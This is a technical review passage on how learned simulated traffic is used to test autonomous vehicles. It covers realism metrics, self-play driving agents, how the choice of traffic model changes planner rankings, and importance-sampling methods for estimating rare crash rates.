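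Cornelisse also looked for errors in Waymo's recordings. In 5,000 randomly chosen training scenes, 4.2% of the trajectories included a collision and 16.3% left the road. The recordings show ordinary driving, so nearly all the collisions must be labelling errors, such as a box drawn slightly too large around a parked car. Some of the road departures may be real, such as when a driver turned into a car park.

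Cornelisse then scored a hypothetical driver that moved exactly like the recorded humans, except that it never collided or left the road. It got 0.72, against 0.82 for an exact copy of the recordings, errors included. A score of 0.72 would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard, though this ranking is rough because the leaderboard uses different scenes. Still, the result shows that a driver can lose points by not repeating a recorded mistake that probably never happened. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites this result as a reason for relying mainly on the rate of physically valid scenes instead. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) warns of the same effect.

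Montali and colleagues had answered part of this objection in 2023, when several entrants designed their models to minimise collisions. They compared this to "trimming the tail of the distribution", arguing that distracted drivers exist and that a bad planner ought to crash in simulation. They also noted that a model can reach a collision rate of zero by standing still. Cornelisse accepts that the organisers offered the score as a test of simulated traffic, not of whether a policy is fit for the road.

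The organisers are right that traffic in which nobody makes mistakes is a poor test of a planner, but their defence holds only if the recorded collisions are real. When a label error makes two cars overlap, a model that reproduces the overlap has learned nothing about distracted drivers. Cornelisse proposes treating safety as a separate requirement. This suits a planner better than it suits test traffic, which needs some careless drivers. Chang and colleagues publish the collision rate next to the realism score, which solves much of the problem without requiring a decision about how careless the drivers should be.

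The same conflict appears in a real simulator. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network, CRAFT, to CAT-K. CRAFT rates each car's possible next moves and makes the suspicious ones less likely. Scenes with a collision fell from 15.7% to 10.8%, but the realism score also fell, from 0.765 to 0.719. The team's explanation for the lower score is that a recording car often can't see why another driver braked, so the recordings contain unexplained stops, and a model gains points by copying them.

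CRAFT probably lost points for being too predictable as well as for being safer. In CAT-K's simulations, cars are on average 3.9 m from the recorded ones, but 2.0 m in the closest run. With CRAFT the figures are 3.5 m and 3.3 m, which suggests that its 32 runs have become nearly identical. Variety tends to raise the realism score. In the 2023 experiments, a model that produced 32 different futures scored 11% higher than one that repeated its most probable future.

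The score also ignores timing. Suppose a recorded car slows for a pedestrian in the third second. A simulated car that drives past the pedestrian and slows in the sixth second has the same mix of speeds. Montali and colleagues pooled the time steps so that the score wouldn't penalize a driver for braking slightly later than the recorded one. As a result, the score has no feature for who went first at a junction, where learned drivers differ from people in the ways that matter most. Cornelisse suggests measuring this directly, through the gaps drivers accept and when they yield.

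### Distance from the recording

The distances in the 2024 table are displacement errors, the simplest alternative to the realism score. Plain self-play's large timing errors show up in its displacement error of 12.7 m, though its realism score was only 0.010 below SMART's. The organisers left displacement error out of the score because a driver may reasonably do something the recorded driver didn't.

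Choosing the closest run separately for each car can also hide conflicts between cars. At a merge, car A may match its recording in a run where it goes first, and car B in another run where B goes first, which can't both happen. Joint displacement error, a measure surveyed in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), avoids this by comparing all the cars with their recordings in the same run.

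*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, from the truck developer PlusAI, measures displacement error on motorways. Its policy, PHASE, trained for 3 billion steps on synthetic traffic and then drove in 512 ten-second scenes, each with at least one lane change, from exiD, a collection of German motorway recordings. Over five seconds, PHASE's cars were on average 2.44 m from the recorded ones, compared with 6.57 m for an earlier self-play method developed for city streets. PHASE's cars reached their goals without causing a collision 96.3% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the earlier method.

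Simulated cars can match recorded driving more closely and still crash more often. In one of PHASE's ablations, replacing the training algorithm with ordinary PPO kept the cars closer to the recordings, at 2.12 m, but raised the collision rate from 0.7% to 2.9%.

### Comparing trajectories through a neural network

The PHASE team also measured realism without relying on hand-picked features. It used the encoder of a network trained to forecast road users' movements to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar driving should produce similar embeddings. The team then compared the distribution of embeddings from 33,398 real motorway trajectories with the distribution from the matching simulations.

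One comparison uses the Fréchet distance. In its usual form, this summarises each cloud by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance $\Sigma$, which describes the spread, and calculates

$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{sim}}\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_{\text{real}}+\Sigma_{\text{sim}}-2(\Sigma_{\text{real}}\Sigma_{\text{sim}})^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance is zero if both clouds have the same centre and spread. It was 5.52 for PHASE, 13% lower than the 6.35 for IDM traffic. A second measure, the energy distance, was 20% lower for PHASE.

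IDM was the only baseline in this test, and it is easy to beat. The paper doesn't give the distance between two samples of real driving, which would show how close 5.52 is to perfect. The real trajectories belong to the company, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Montali and colleagues had considered measures of this kind for WOSAC but rejected them because reducing a whole dataset to one mean and one covariance makes the result insensitive to individual scenes. A learned embedding can pick up patterns that nobody thought to list, but an engineer can't easily find out which ones, whereas a WOSAC score comes with a breakdown by feature.

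### Eight seconds of ordinary driving

All of these measures depend on what the recordings contain. Waymo cut its clips from 103,354 segments of 20 seconds, about 574 hours in total. If the recording cars averaged 40 km/h, they covered around 23,000 km. At the US average of one police-reported crash every 829,000 km, the expected number of crashes among them is about 0.03, or about 0.3 if each scene also held ten other moving cars. The dataset is far too small to show how people crash, though the thousands of apparent collisions in it make that harder to notice.

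Near misses are more common than crashes, but averaging hides errors in how they are simulated. If one scene in a thousand contains a dangerous conflict and the simulated drivers get it completely wrong, the realism score drops by less than 0.001. A change in how the model handles ordinary lane-following could easily offset that. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset has few examples of rare driving situations, and suggest adding synthetic conflicts or searching recordings for more close calls.

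The short clips also miss failures that develop slowly. In the CRAFT experiments, Wang and colleagues found that abnormal behaviour in CAT-K's traffic became more frequent as a run went on, so a simulation lasting several minutes could be much worse than the first eight seconds suggest. WOSAC also leaves out any road user who appears after the simulation begins, such as a child who runs out from behind a parked van.

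The entrant simulates the car that recorded the data as well as the traffic around it. The rules require a separate model for that car so that a developer could later replace it with new driving software, but nobody does this during scoring. Montali and colleagues recommend testing entries with driving software that the entrant doesn't control. Until someone does, a high realism score reflects how traffic behaves around the entrant's own model of the car, and a vehicle under test may drive differently.

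## What goes wrong when the test traffic is learned

Developers test a vehicle in simulated traffic to estimate how often it would crash among human drivers. The crash rate depends on the other drivers as well as the vehicle, because people often prevent a crash by braking when a vehicle makes a dangerous move. If simulated drivers avoid crashes better than people do, the vehicle looks safer than it is. If they drive into the vehicle through their own errors, developers spend time looking for faults the vehicle does not have.

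### Drivers who forgive too much

In a made-up example, a vehicle makes ten dangerous cut-ins per 1,000 km, each of which would end in a crash if nobody reacted. Real drivers prevent 90% of these crashes, and simulated drivers prevent 99%.

| | Among real drivers | Among simulated drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-ins per 1,000 km | 10 | 10 |
| Crashes that other drivers avert | 9 | 9.9 |
| Crashes that happen | 1 | 0.1 |

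An error of nine percentage points matters this much because the crash rate depends on the share of potential crashes that other drivers fail to avert, which is ten times smaller in the simulation. The developer sees one crash every 10,000 km, while the same vehicle on a real road would have one every 1,000 km. Considerate simulated drivers may also leave larger gaps, giving the vehicle less need to cut in dangerously. If that halved its dangerous cut-ins, the test would understate the crash rate twentyfold.

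Self-play tends to produce drivers that make up for other drivers' errors, because each agent loses reward in any crash, whoever caused it. The agents are also always attentive, except for the few that GIGAFLOW makes inattentive. A GIGAFLOW agent can respond to a cut-in within 0.3 s. At 15 m/s, a person who takes 1.5 s travels 18 m farther before braking.

In the Tartu team's junction tests, the car from the side road often went first without priority, yet no cars collided. A test that counts crashes would pass the side-road driver, although a human driver on the main road might not have braked for it.

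People may also be less considerate towards autonomous vehicles than towards one another. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reports, from Waymo's recordings, that drivers cutting in left a median gap of 7.58 m ahead of an autonomous vehicle and 9.57 m ahead of a human-driven one. The gap is a rough measure of danger, since speed matters too. But if the difference reflects how people treat autonomous vehicles, traffic modelled on how people drive around one another contains too few close cut-ins. The anchor in spiced self-play would not correct this, because it did not learn from the drivers who cut in.

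Counting dangerous moves instead of crashes partly solves this problem. In the example, the vehicle makes ten dangerous cut-ins per 1,000 km in both kinds of traffic, so that count is right even though the crash count is ten times too low. The developer has to define "dangerous", for instance as forcing the car behind to brake harder than 4 m/s². The count is still too low if considerate traffic leads the vehicle to cut in less often.

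Developers can also add the kinds of crash that people have. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which generates test scenes from real crash data. In these scenes, an imitation-trained planner often responded late or not at all, particularly when the car ahead slowed down. Traffic in which everyone brakes early and gently would rarely expose that weakness.

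### Crashes that the vehicle did not cause

Simulated drivers can also be too clumsy. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) calls a simulated driver reliable if it consistently behaves as its designer intended. A driver meant to represent ordinary traffic should almost never crash, while one meant to stress the vehicle being tested should reliably cause near-collisions. Two leading imitation models of 2024 fell short of the first standard, as their cars collided in 5 to 6% of Waymo scenes and left the road in 6 to 12%.

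Suppose the vehicle under test causes a crash in one scene out of 1,000, and the surrounding cars drive into it in ten others. The developer sees 11 crashes and has to examine all of them to find the one the vehicle caused. If a new version of the software doubles the number of crashes the vehicle causes, the total rises from 11 to 12, which is easy to mistake for chance.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested whether self-play could make simulated drivers more reliable. They trained a small network, with about 50,000 parameters, on 10,000 Waymo scenes for a day on one GPU. Agents earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. In 10,000 new scenes, on average, 99.8% of the cars in a scene reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Many of these cars started right beside their goals. Among those that had to drive more than 2 m, 99.4%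 reached their goals, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road.

These are rates per car, but one badly driven car can spoil a whole test scene. In about 9% of the scenes, at least one car crashed, left the road or ran out of time. The team concludes that its agents still fall short of what fully automated testing needs. The worst failures clustered at roundabouts, tight corners, crowded junctions and fast highways, which developers are likely to want to test most.

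The cars did much worse in situations unlike their training data. In the recordings, fewer than 2% of drivers made a U-turn or reversed, and most of those who reversed were only leaving a parking space. The team took 13 scenes containing 27 cars and moved each car's goal to a point behind it. The share of cars that reached their goals dropped from 100% to 53.5%, and 10% collided. After 15 more minutes of training on the 13 scenes, every car succeeded. But the team tested the cars on the same scenes used for this extra training, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle other unfamiliar situations.

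The vehicle under test is itself unfamiliar to the simulated drivers, because they did not train with it. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how well learned traffic copes when a vehicle departs from what was recorded. A planner proposed new paths for the car that recorded each nuPlan scene. The researchers kept paths that a real car could follow and that would force others to react, and checked each one by hand. This gave 2,636 scenes in which the vehicle turns a different way, drives in a different position or moves at a different speed. The researchers counted the surrounding cars that hit the vehicle and were at fault.

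| Model controlling the traffic | Cars at fault per scene, model also drives the vehicle | Cars at fault per scene, vehicle follows its own path |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CAT-K | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| TrajTok | 0.010 | 0.141 |

TrajTok is an imitation model like SMART and CAT-K. When such a model drives every car, it can make one car go and the other wait. It can't coordinate them this way when other software controls one of them. But part of the eleven- to fifteenfold increase comes from the paths, which Zhang and colleagues selected to create conflicts. The car on the selected path also doesn't react to the others, so it never helps to avoid a crash.

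A higher realism score does not guarantee better reactions. CAT-K moved more like the recorded cars than SMART did but was no better at avoiding the vehicle. Models generally reacted better when they received new observations of the scene more often, at least at rates above once a second. In the main tests they received them twice a second, so a car moving at 15 m/s could travel 7.5 m before responding to what the vehicle had done. The benchmark includes no self-play traffic. Chang and colleagues, who anchored self-play to a large imitation model, report that their traffic avoids false collisions often seen with imitation-based traffic.

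Hand-written traffic creates false faults too, and GIGAFLOW's 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes are an example. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blamed more than half of them on IDM cars, but most of the others had a different cause:

| Cause they assigned | Collisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable behaviour by IDM cars, such as swerving into the vehicle | 104 | 55.6% |
| Vehicle already overlapping another road user at the start, usually a pedestrian | 78 | 41.7% |
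| GIGAFLOW's policy | 5 | 2.7% |

The raw count overstates the policy's collision rate by a factor of 37. Even among the five, the team found contributing factors. In one, the policy was trying to escape an IDM car approaching fast from behind. Overlaps at the start come from errors in the recorded data, so better-behaved traffic would not remove them.

Another examiner might have assigned more than five to the policy. A useful check is to run a second, unrelated driver through each scene that ended in a crash. If that driver also crashes, the scene or the traffic may be at fault, although both drivers may share the same weakness.

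### When the vehicle and its traffic learned together

GIGAFLOW's best-known safety result comes from traffic made up entirely of copies of the policy being tested. The cars drove an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. That is 3.6 times the average distance between police-reported crashes in the United States, and about 120 times the 24,800 km per crash that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite for San Francisco.

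The team made every driver cautious, reduced the noise, and let the drivers decide more often than in training. None of the drivers was human, and every car knew the exact positions and speeds of its neighbours. The result therefore measures how often careful copies of one driver collide in good conditions. On a road, the same driver would meet people with different habits and would have to rely on imperfect sensors.

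The policy's results in Waymax suggest how much its collision rate depends on its surroundings. The Waymax scenes cover less than 100 m each, or under 4,410 km altogether. Counting only the five collisions that the team assigned to the policy, it crashed at least once every 880 km on average, more than 3,000 times the rate among copies of itself. The difference doesn't measure how badly the policy would drive among people, because Waymax adds recording errors and IDM cars of its own.

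Copies of one learned driver can share habits and weaknesses that distort a test. If every car expects the nearer car to go first at a junction, a test vehicle with the same habit gets through without trouble, and the test understates how often it would crash among people who go by priority. A shared weakness can instead make the test overstate crashes. Suppose two nearby drivers each misjudge a fallen load on the road 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both get it wrong once in 10,000 encounters. If they are copies that fail in exactly the same circumstances, both get it wrong once in 100, and the simulation contains pile-ups that a more varied group of drivers would have avoided.

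In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested whether more training removes self-play drivers' dependence on familiar partners. They trained drivers for 100 billion steps and tested versions saved along the way on 1,000 difficult Waymo scenes. Drivers trained on a simple reward had almost no at-fault collisions among copies of themselves. Among IDM cars, their at-fault collision rate was about ten times higher and did not steadily improve with training. The gap was even wider for drivers trained on a more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping. Two members of the team, Cornelisse and Vinitsky, have spent years developing self-play for driving, so the result goes against their interests.

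Randomising driving styles, as GIGAFLOW does, seems to help. Distelzweig and colleagues call it a compelling solution, though one that takes a lot of computation, and GIGAFLOW's scores among IDM cars support them. An anchor fitted to human data reduces collisions with outsiders, but drivers still collide with them more often than with copies of themselves. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, drivers with an anchor fitted to 30 minutes of human data collided in 0.2% of cases among copies and 2.0% among replayed human traffic, compared with 1.0% and 2.7% for drivers without one. Testing the anchored drivers only among copies would therefore have understated their collision rate in replayed traffic tenfold, although part of the difference arises because replayed cars can't brake.

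The commercial risk is that one supplier provides both the driver and the traffic. Wu and colleagues present TerraZero's ability to train both planners and simulated road users as a strength. They tested the planner on nuPlan and InterPlan, which supply their own IDM traffic, so it did not drive among copies of itself. A developer who adopts the whole system needs the same separation between planner and test traffic, and should keep at least one kind of traffic out of the vehicle's training.

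Training the vehicle and the test traffic in separate runs is not enough if both runs use the same simulator. GIGAFLOW's agents have no indicators, for example, so a vehicle trained there would not learn to respond to another car's indicator. Testing it against traffic trained there could not reveal this, because that traffic never signals.

### When the traffic decides which planner wins

Developers often use simulation to choose between planners, and for that the planners' ranking matters more than their crash rates. BehaviorBench, a benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, tests each planner in eight kinds of traffic. A planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise its score depends on comfort and how well it follows the lane.

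The table gives the average scores on 1,000 randomly chosen Waymo scenes. PDM-Closed is the hand-written planner that does well on nuPlan. The self-play planner learned from a simple reward for reaching its goal without crashing or leaving the road. The hybrid uses PDM-Closed until all of PDM-Closed's candidate paths score zero, then switches to the self-play policy.

| Surrounding traffic | PDM-Closed | Self-play planner | Hybrid |
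|---|---|---|---|
| The same self-play policy | 67.1 | 64.6 | 75.4 |
| IDM | 63.9 | 58.1 | 69.1 |
| SMART | 61.1 | 56.8 | 68.2 |
| Replayed recordings | 56.9 | 53.4 | 65.1 |
| Varied self-play, aggressive | 55.4 | 58.0 | 63.3 |
| Varied self-play, normal | 53.6 | 55.3 | 61.7 |
| Varied self-play, mixture of styles | 51.6 | 55.4 | 60.3 |
| Varied self-play, cautious | 47.7 | 52.3 | 55.5 |

PDM-Closed beats the self-play planner in four kinds of traffic and loses to it in the other four. In the last four rows, a single network with reward conditioning like GIGAFLOW's controls the traffic. A developer would choose PDM-Closed after testing only among IDM cars, but the self-play planner after testing only among these varied drivers. The planners' scores differ by 1.7 to 5.8 points, which is more than the spread of at most 1.6 between three training runs of the self-play planner.

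The self-play policy makes the easiest traffic for all three planners, including the hand-written one. It is also the least realistic of the driver models, with a realism score of 0.64 on these scenes, compared with 0.67 for IDM, 0.74 for SMART and 0.80 for the recordings. Its traffic may be easy partly because the simulator removes cars when they reach their goals, so cars that hurry leave the road emptier.

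Cautious traffic is the hardest for a planner, because slow drivers who keep large gaps block it when it has only a few seconds to reach its goal. Considerate traffic can therefore lower a planner's progress score while hiding its dangerous moves.

The ranking also depends on the choice of scenes. In the 1,000 difficult scenes, the self-play planner beats PDM-Closed in every kind of traffic, scoring 45.1 to 24.1 among IDM cars. In replayed traffic, it ties with SMART used as a planner, scoring 37.1 to SMART's 38.3 with a spread of 3.1 between training runs. The paper nevertheless reports that, leaving out the hybrid, the self-play planner scores highest in these scenes against every kind of traffic.

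When Peng and colleagues replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with learned ones, the ranking of two planners reversed on the hard set of scenes. The hand-written PDM-Closed beat the imitation-trained Diffusion Planner by 75.2 to 68.8 in IDM traffic but lost to it by 67.3 to 75.7 in learned traffic. On the random set, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8.4 points to 2.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that hand-written planners had been benefiting from IDM's simple behaviour.

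More realistic traffic is a reasonable explanation for the gains, but similarities between the planner and the traffic could produce the same result. Diffusion Planner and the learned traffic are both diffusion models, which turn random noise into driving paths step by step, and both learned from nuPlan recordings. The type of model probably doesn't matter, because PlanTF, an imitation-trained planner of a different type, gained even more from the switch, going from 60.3 to 73.4. The recordings could still matter, since a planner trained on them may do best in traffic trained on them too. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of more realistic traffic.

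Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART as the learned traffic on nuPlan and retested 14 planners. Nearly all scores fell, and imitation-trained planners did worse in simple scenes, where Peng and colleagues had found that most of them improved. Many planners scored higher in lane changes and turns, however. A developer's choice of learned traffic model can therefore change a planner's test results.

The most practical remedy is to report results in several kinds of traffic and trust the conclusions that hold in all of them. For example, *BehaviorBench*'s hybrid planner comes first in every row of the table. *Driving is a Game* (2025) does this in part, testing its planner among IDM and SMART cars as well as in replayed traffic. Several tests help only if the traffic models are different. The four varied self-play rows use one network with different settings, so they are weaker evidence than four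 independent models would be.

### Tests that are hard to explain or repeat

An engineer can see why an IDM car braked from its formula, but a learned driver has no such formula. To identify which neighbours mattered to their learned driver, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed one road user at a time and measured how much the policy's action probabilities and the critic's estimate of future reward changed. A speeding car approaching a queue at a red light, for example, lowers the critic's estimate even when the policy can do nothing about the car. But an engineer still has to rerun the scene to find out what the driver would have done if a neighbour had been two metres further away.

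CrashSim's evaluator uses a language model to explain a planner's failures. It attributed the imitation-trained planner's late braking to too few rare collisions in the training data, and recommended adding more. This is plausible, but confirming it would require retraining the planner with the extra data and testing it again.

Repairs to learned traffic make comparisons over time difficult. When simulated drivers couldn't make U-turns, Cornelisse and colleagues fixed this with 15 minutes of further training. Such training changes the same network that handles merges and roundabouts, so behaviour there may change too. Repeating the original training also gives a different driver. Three self-play planners, trained identically except for their random starting points, scored 37.1 on average on the difficult scenes in replayed traffic, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The same variation presumably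 appears when such a policy serves as the traffic.

Suppose version 4 of the driving software scored 80 in last year's traffic and version 5 scores 83 in this year's. The three-point gain could come from the software or from the traffic. To find out, the developer has to run both versions in both kinds of traffic, which doubles the work and requires having kept the old traffic policy. Saving the network's parameters, the simulator version and the random seeds makes this possible. Hagedorn and colleagues made their traffic repeatable more simply, by always using SMART's most probable move. This removes chance from the test, but also the less likely things that drivers do.

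### The case for learned traffic

All of these problems matter less when compared with the alternatives. A test that replays recordings is perfectly repeatable, but it tests the wrong thing once the vehicle leaves the recorded path. In the scenes of Zhang and colleagues, replayed traffic collided with the vehicle in 83% of cases, and an average of 0.98 cars per scene were at fault. The three imitation models in the table cut that average to about 0.14, but they still made far too many mistakes for a safety estimate.

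IDM traffic reacts, but it penalises ordinary human driving. On nuPlan's random scenes, Peng and colleagues scored the recorded human drivers at 75.9 in IDM traffic, well below PDM-Closed's 91.6, and at 94.3 in their learned traffic. The drives were ordinary, so most of the 24 points the humans lost in IDM traffic must have been deducted wrongly. The comparison somewhat favours learned traffic, because some of its cars were replayed.

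Learned traffic is also easier to vary. Distelzweig and colleagues used the reward weights as an input and got drivers that behaved as intended, with the aggressive style colliding more often than the normal and cautious ones. An engineer can make IDM cars follow more closely, but no setting in the formula makes them contest a merge. Hagedorn and colleagues recommend testing with SMART traffic as the new standard for nuPlan.

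The strength of the case for learned traffic depends on the purpose of the test. For finding faults, the traffic only has to produce situations that could happen. An engineer can watch each crash and decide whether the vehicle should have avoided it, so a false alarm wastes only some time. For choosing between two planners, the traffic must not favor either one, which engineers can partly check by running both planners in several independent kinds of traffic. For estimating a crash rate, the traffic has to respond to the vehicle's mistakes as often and as well as people do, and none of the experiments above measured that against real drivers.

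IDM is still worth running alongside learned traffic because it takes little compute and is easy to audit. If a planner passes in one kind of traffic and fails in the other, the scenes where the results differ are a sensible place to start investigating.

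## Estimating rare crashes from simulated traffic

Fatal crashes are so rare that a developer can't wait for enough of them to happen. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to prove themselves. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A vehicle with a death rate of $F$ per mile has a chance of $(1-F)^n$ of covering $n$ miles without one. To claim with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers, the developer needs a death-free run so long that a vehicle with the human rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

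$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

That is about 442 million km, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. One death during that driving would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles (700 million km).

A death-free run only puts an upper limit on the rate. Measuring the rate takes much more driving, as Kalra and Paddock show for deaths and for police-reported crashes, which are 174 times as common:

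| Aim, with 95% confidence | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no worse than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 51 million |
| Show that the vehicle is better, if its rate is 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 65 million |

Simulated driving is cheaper. At GIGAFLOW's cost of under $5 per million km, 442 million km would cost about $2,200. But GIGAFLOW's drivers are small networks that take lists of objects as input. A real car's complete software runs far more slowly, and a developer has to repeat the test for each new version, so it is useful to get the same precision from fewer kilometers.

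### Making crashes common and counting them for less

If a vehicle crashes with probability $p$ in each encounter and a developer simulates $n$ encounters, the relative error of the estimated crash rate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of crashes. Reducing the error to 10% therefore requires about 100 crashes. For a vehicle that crashes in one encounter out of a million, that means simulating about 100 million encounters.

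Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour more frequent and then corrects for having done so. In this made-up case, every crash begins with another driver cutting in dangerously:

| | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dangerous cut-in | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance that the vehicle then crashes | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of a crash per encounter | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200 |
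| Encounters needed for 100 crashes | 100 million | 20,000 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |

The weight is the probability of the cut-in in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in altered traffic, 0.0001/0.5. The developer sees 100 crashes in 20,000 encounters, a raw rate of 0.5%, and multiplying by 0.0002 gives one in a million again. The test is 5,000 times shorter. When an encounter $x$ contains many decisions, its weight is the product of the ratios for all of them:

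$$W(x) = \prod_{k} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here $u_k$ is what the other drivers do in situation $s_k$, $P$ is its probability in ordinary traffic, and $q$ is its probability in altered traffic.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered traffic doesn't make some kind of crash more frequent. Suppose the vehicle also crashes once in a million encounters without any cut-in, which doubles its true rate. Only 10,000 of the 20,000 altered encounters have no cut-in, so the test has a 99% chance of showing no such crash. The developer then reports half the true rate with an error bar of 10%. In the remaining 1% of tests, one such crash appears with a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 100 per million. The estimates average to the true rate over many repetitions, but a developer who runs the test once can't rely on that.

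### Dense reinforcement learning

A simulator that makes flowing traffic dangerous must choose which cars to alter and when, and poor choices produce oversized weights. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to help with this choice in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). The surrounding cars follow a model fitted to recorded human driving. Every 0.1 s, the model assigns a probability to each of 33 actions: 31 levels of acceleration and a lane change to either side. When a crash is possible within a second or so, a separate calculation picks the most threatening car and manoeuvre. The network sets only the probability of that manoeuvre, and all the other cars keep following the model.

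The network's reward is zero for an episode without a crash and

$$r = -W_{\pi}(x)\,W_{b}(x)$$

for one with a crash. $W_\pi$ is the episode's weight under the network in training, and $W_b$ is its weight under a fixed policy that generates the training episodes. The average of this product is the only part of the estimate's variance that the network can change. A large $W_\pi$ means that the network stages a crash too seldom for how often it happens in ordinary traffic, so the penalty teaches it to stage likely crashes often and far-fetched ones rarely. When Feng and colleagues let the network generate its own training episodes, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. A plausible reason is that it kept practising crashes it already knew and neglected others.

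"Dense" refers to the training data. The program discards every step at which no crash is near and links the remaining steps. In a simpler experiment, where a network steered eight cars only to make the vehicle crash, this removed 99.3% of the steps. Without the filter, the network learned nothing. GIGAFLOW's advantage filtering is similar, but it keeps surprising steps rather than dangerous ones.

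On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating one vehicle's crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests of 400 m each in ordinary traffic and 91,000 in the altered traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The altered traffic had to produce roughly ten times as many crashes for the same precision, because crashes with unequal weights carry less information than the same number with equal weights. The speed-up fell to about 940 times for 25 km trips. The traffic did not need retraining to test a second vehicle model. When a real car drove among virtual traffic on two physical test tracks, 156 and 117 tests were enough. Feng and colleagues calculated that ordinary traffic would take more than 20 million.

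They checked the reweighting against 234 million episodes of ordinary traffic. At a crash rate of $1.58\times10^{-7}$ per episode, those episodes included about 37 crashes, enough to rule out a large error but not one of 20%.

### Errors that reweighting leaves in place

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased in a narrow sense, meaning that altered traffic gives the same result on average as the unaltered model of human driving. They also argue that results in the model can represent safety on real roads, because the model comes entirely from recorded driving. That argument holds only if the model reproduces both dangerous and ordinary moves accurately.

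Suppose the simulated drivers in the cut-in example cut in dangerously once in 20,000 encounters, half as often as real drivers do. The weight of each crash then drops to 0.0001. The estimate is 0.50 ± 0.05 crashes per million encounters after 20,000 altered encounters and 0.500 ± 0.005 after two million, but the true rate is 1 per million. More runs shrink the error bar without correcting the estimate, and importance sampling only reduces the number of runs needed to reach the same wrong value.

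Learned traffic has the same problem. GIGAFLOW's policy gives a probability for each of its 12 actions, so a developer could easily calculate importance weights for its traffic. This would give a precise crash rate among GIGAFLOW drivers, not among human drivers.

A model can fit everyday driving well and still estimate crash rates badly. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained a network to predict a driver's next acceleration and how far the driver might deviate from it. When they drew the deviations at random from the usual bell curve, simulated human drivers covered 35.3 million miles without a crash, although the real rate of about 2 per million miles implies around 70. Deviations of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common in the recordings as the bell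 curve predicts. When they used a distribution that allows for more extreme deviations, the simulated drivers had 3.1 crashes per million miles.

Chen and colleagues conclude that their distribution reproduces real crash rates, since the simulated rate of 3.1 per million miles does not differ significantly from the real rate of 2. Their test statistic implies, however, that the 3.1 comes from only four or five simulated crashes, so the model's long-run rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 per million miles. The evidence against the bell curve is strong, but many more simulated miles are needed to support this replacement.

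Simulated crashes can also differ from real ones in how they unfold. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* reports that 22% of the crashes generated by CrashSim included an emergency response, compared with 32% of real ones. Without the real crash records that guide the generator, the figure fell to 12%.

### Tuning simulated drivers to crash statistics

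A more direct remedy is to adjust the simulated drivers until they crash as often as people do. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026), by a team that overlaps with the one behind dense reinforcement learning, makes drivers occasionally overlook one of their six nearest neighbours. The researchers start from a study of crash causes that attributes 41% of driver errors to recognition failures and 33% to bad decisions. A program then raises or lowers the probability of each error, by at most a factor of two per round, until the simulated frequency of each crash type resembles the real one.

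The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), reports that the tuned drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles in a virtual copy of a University of Michigan test track, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. The agreement shows that the tuning worked, but it is weak evidence that the drivers will respond realistically to an autonomous vehicle, because a crash rate depends on both how often drivers make dangerous moves and how often others fail to avert the crash.

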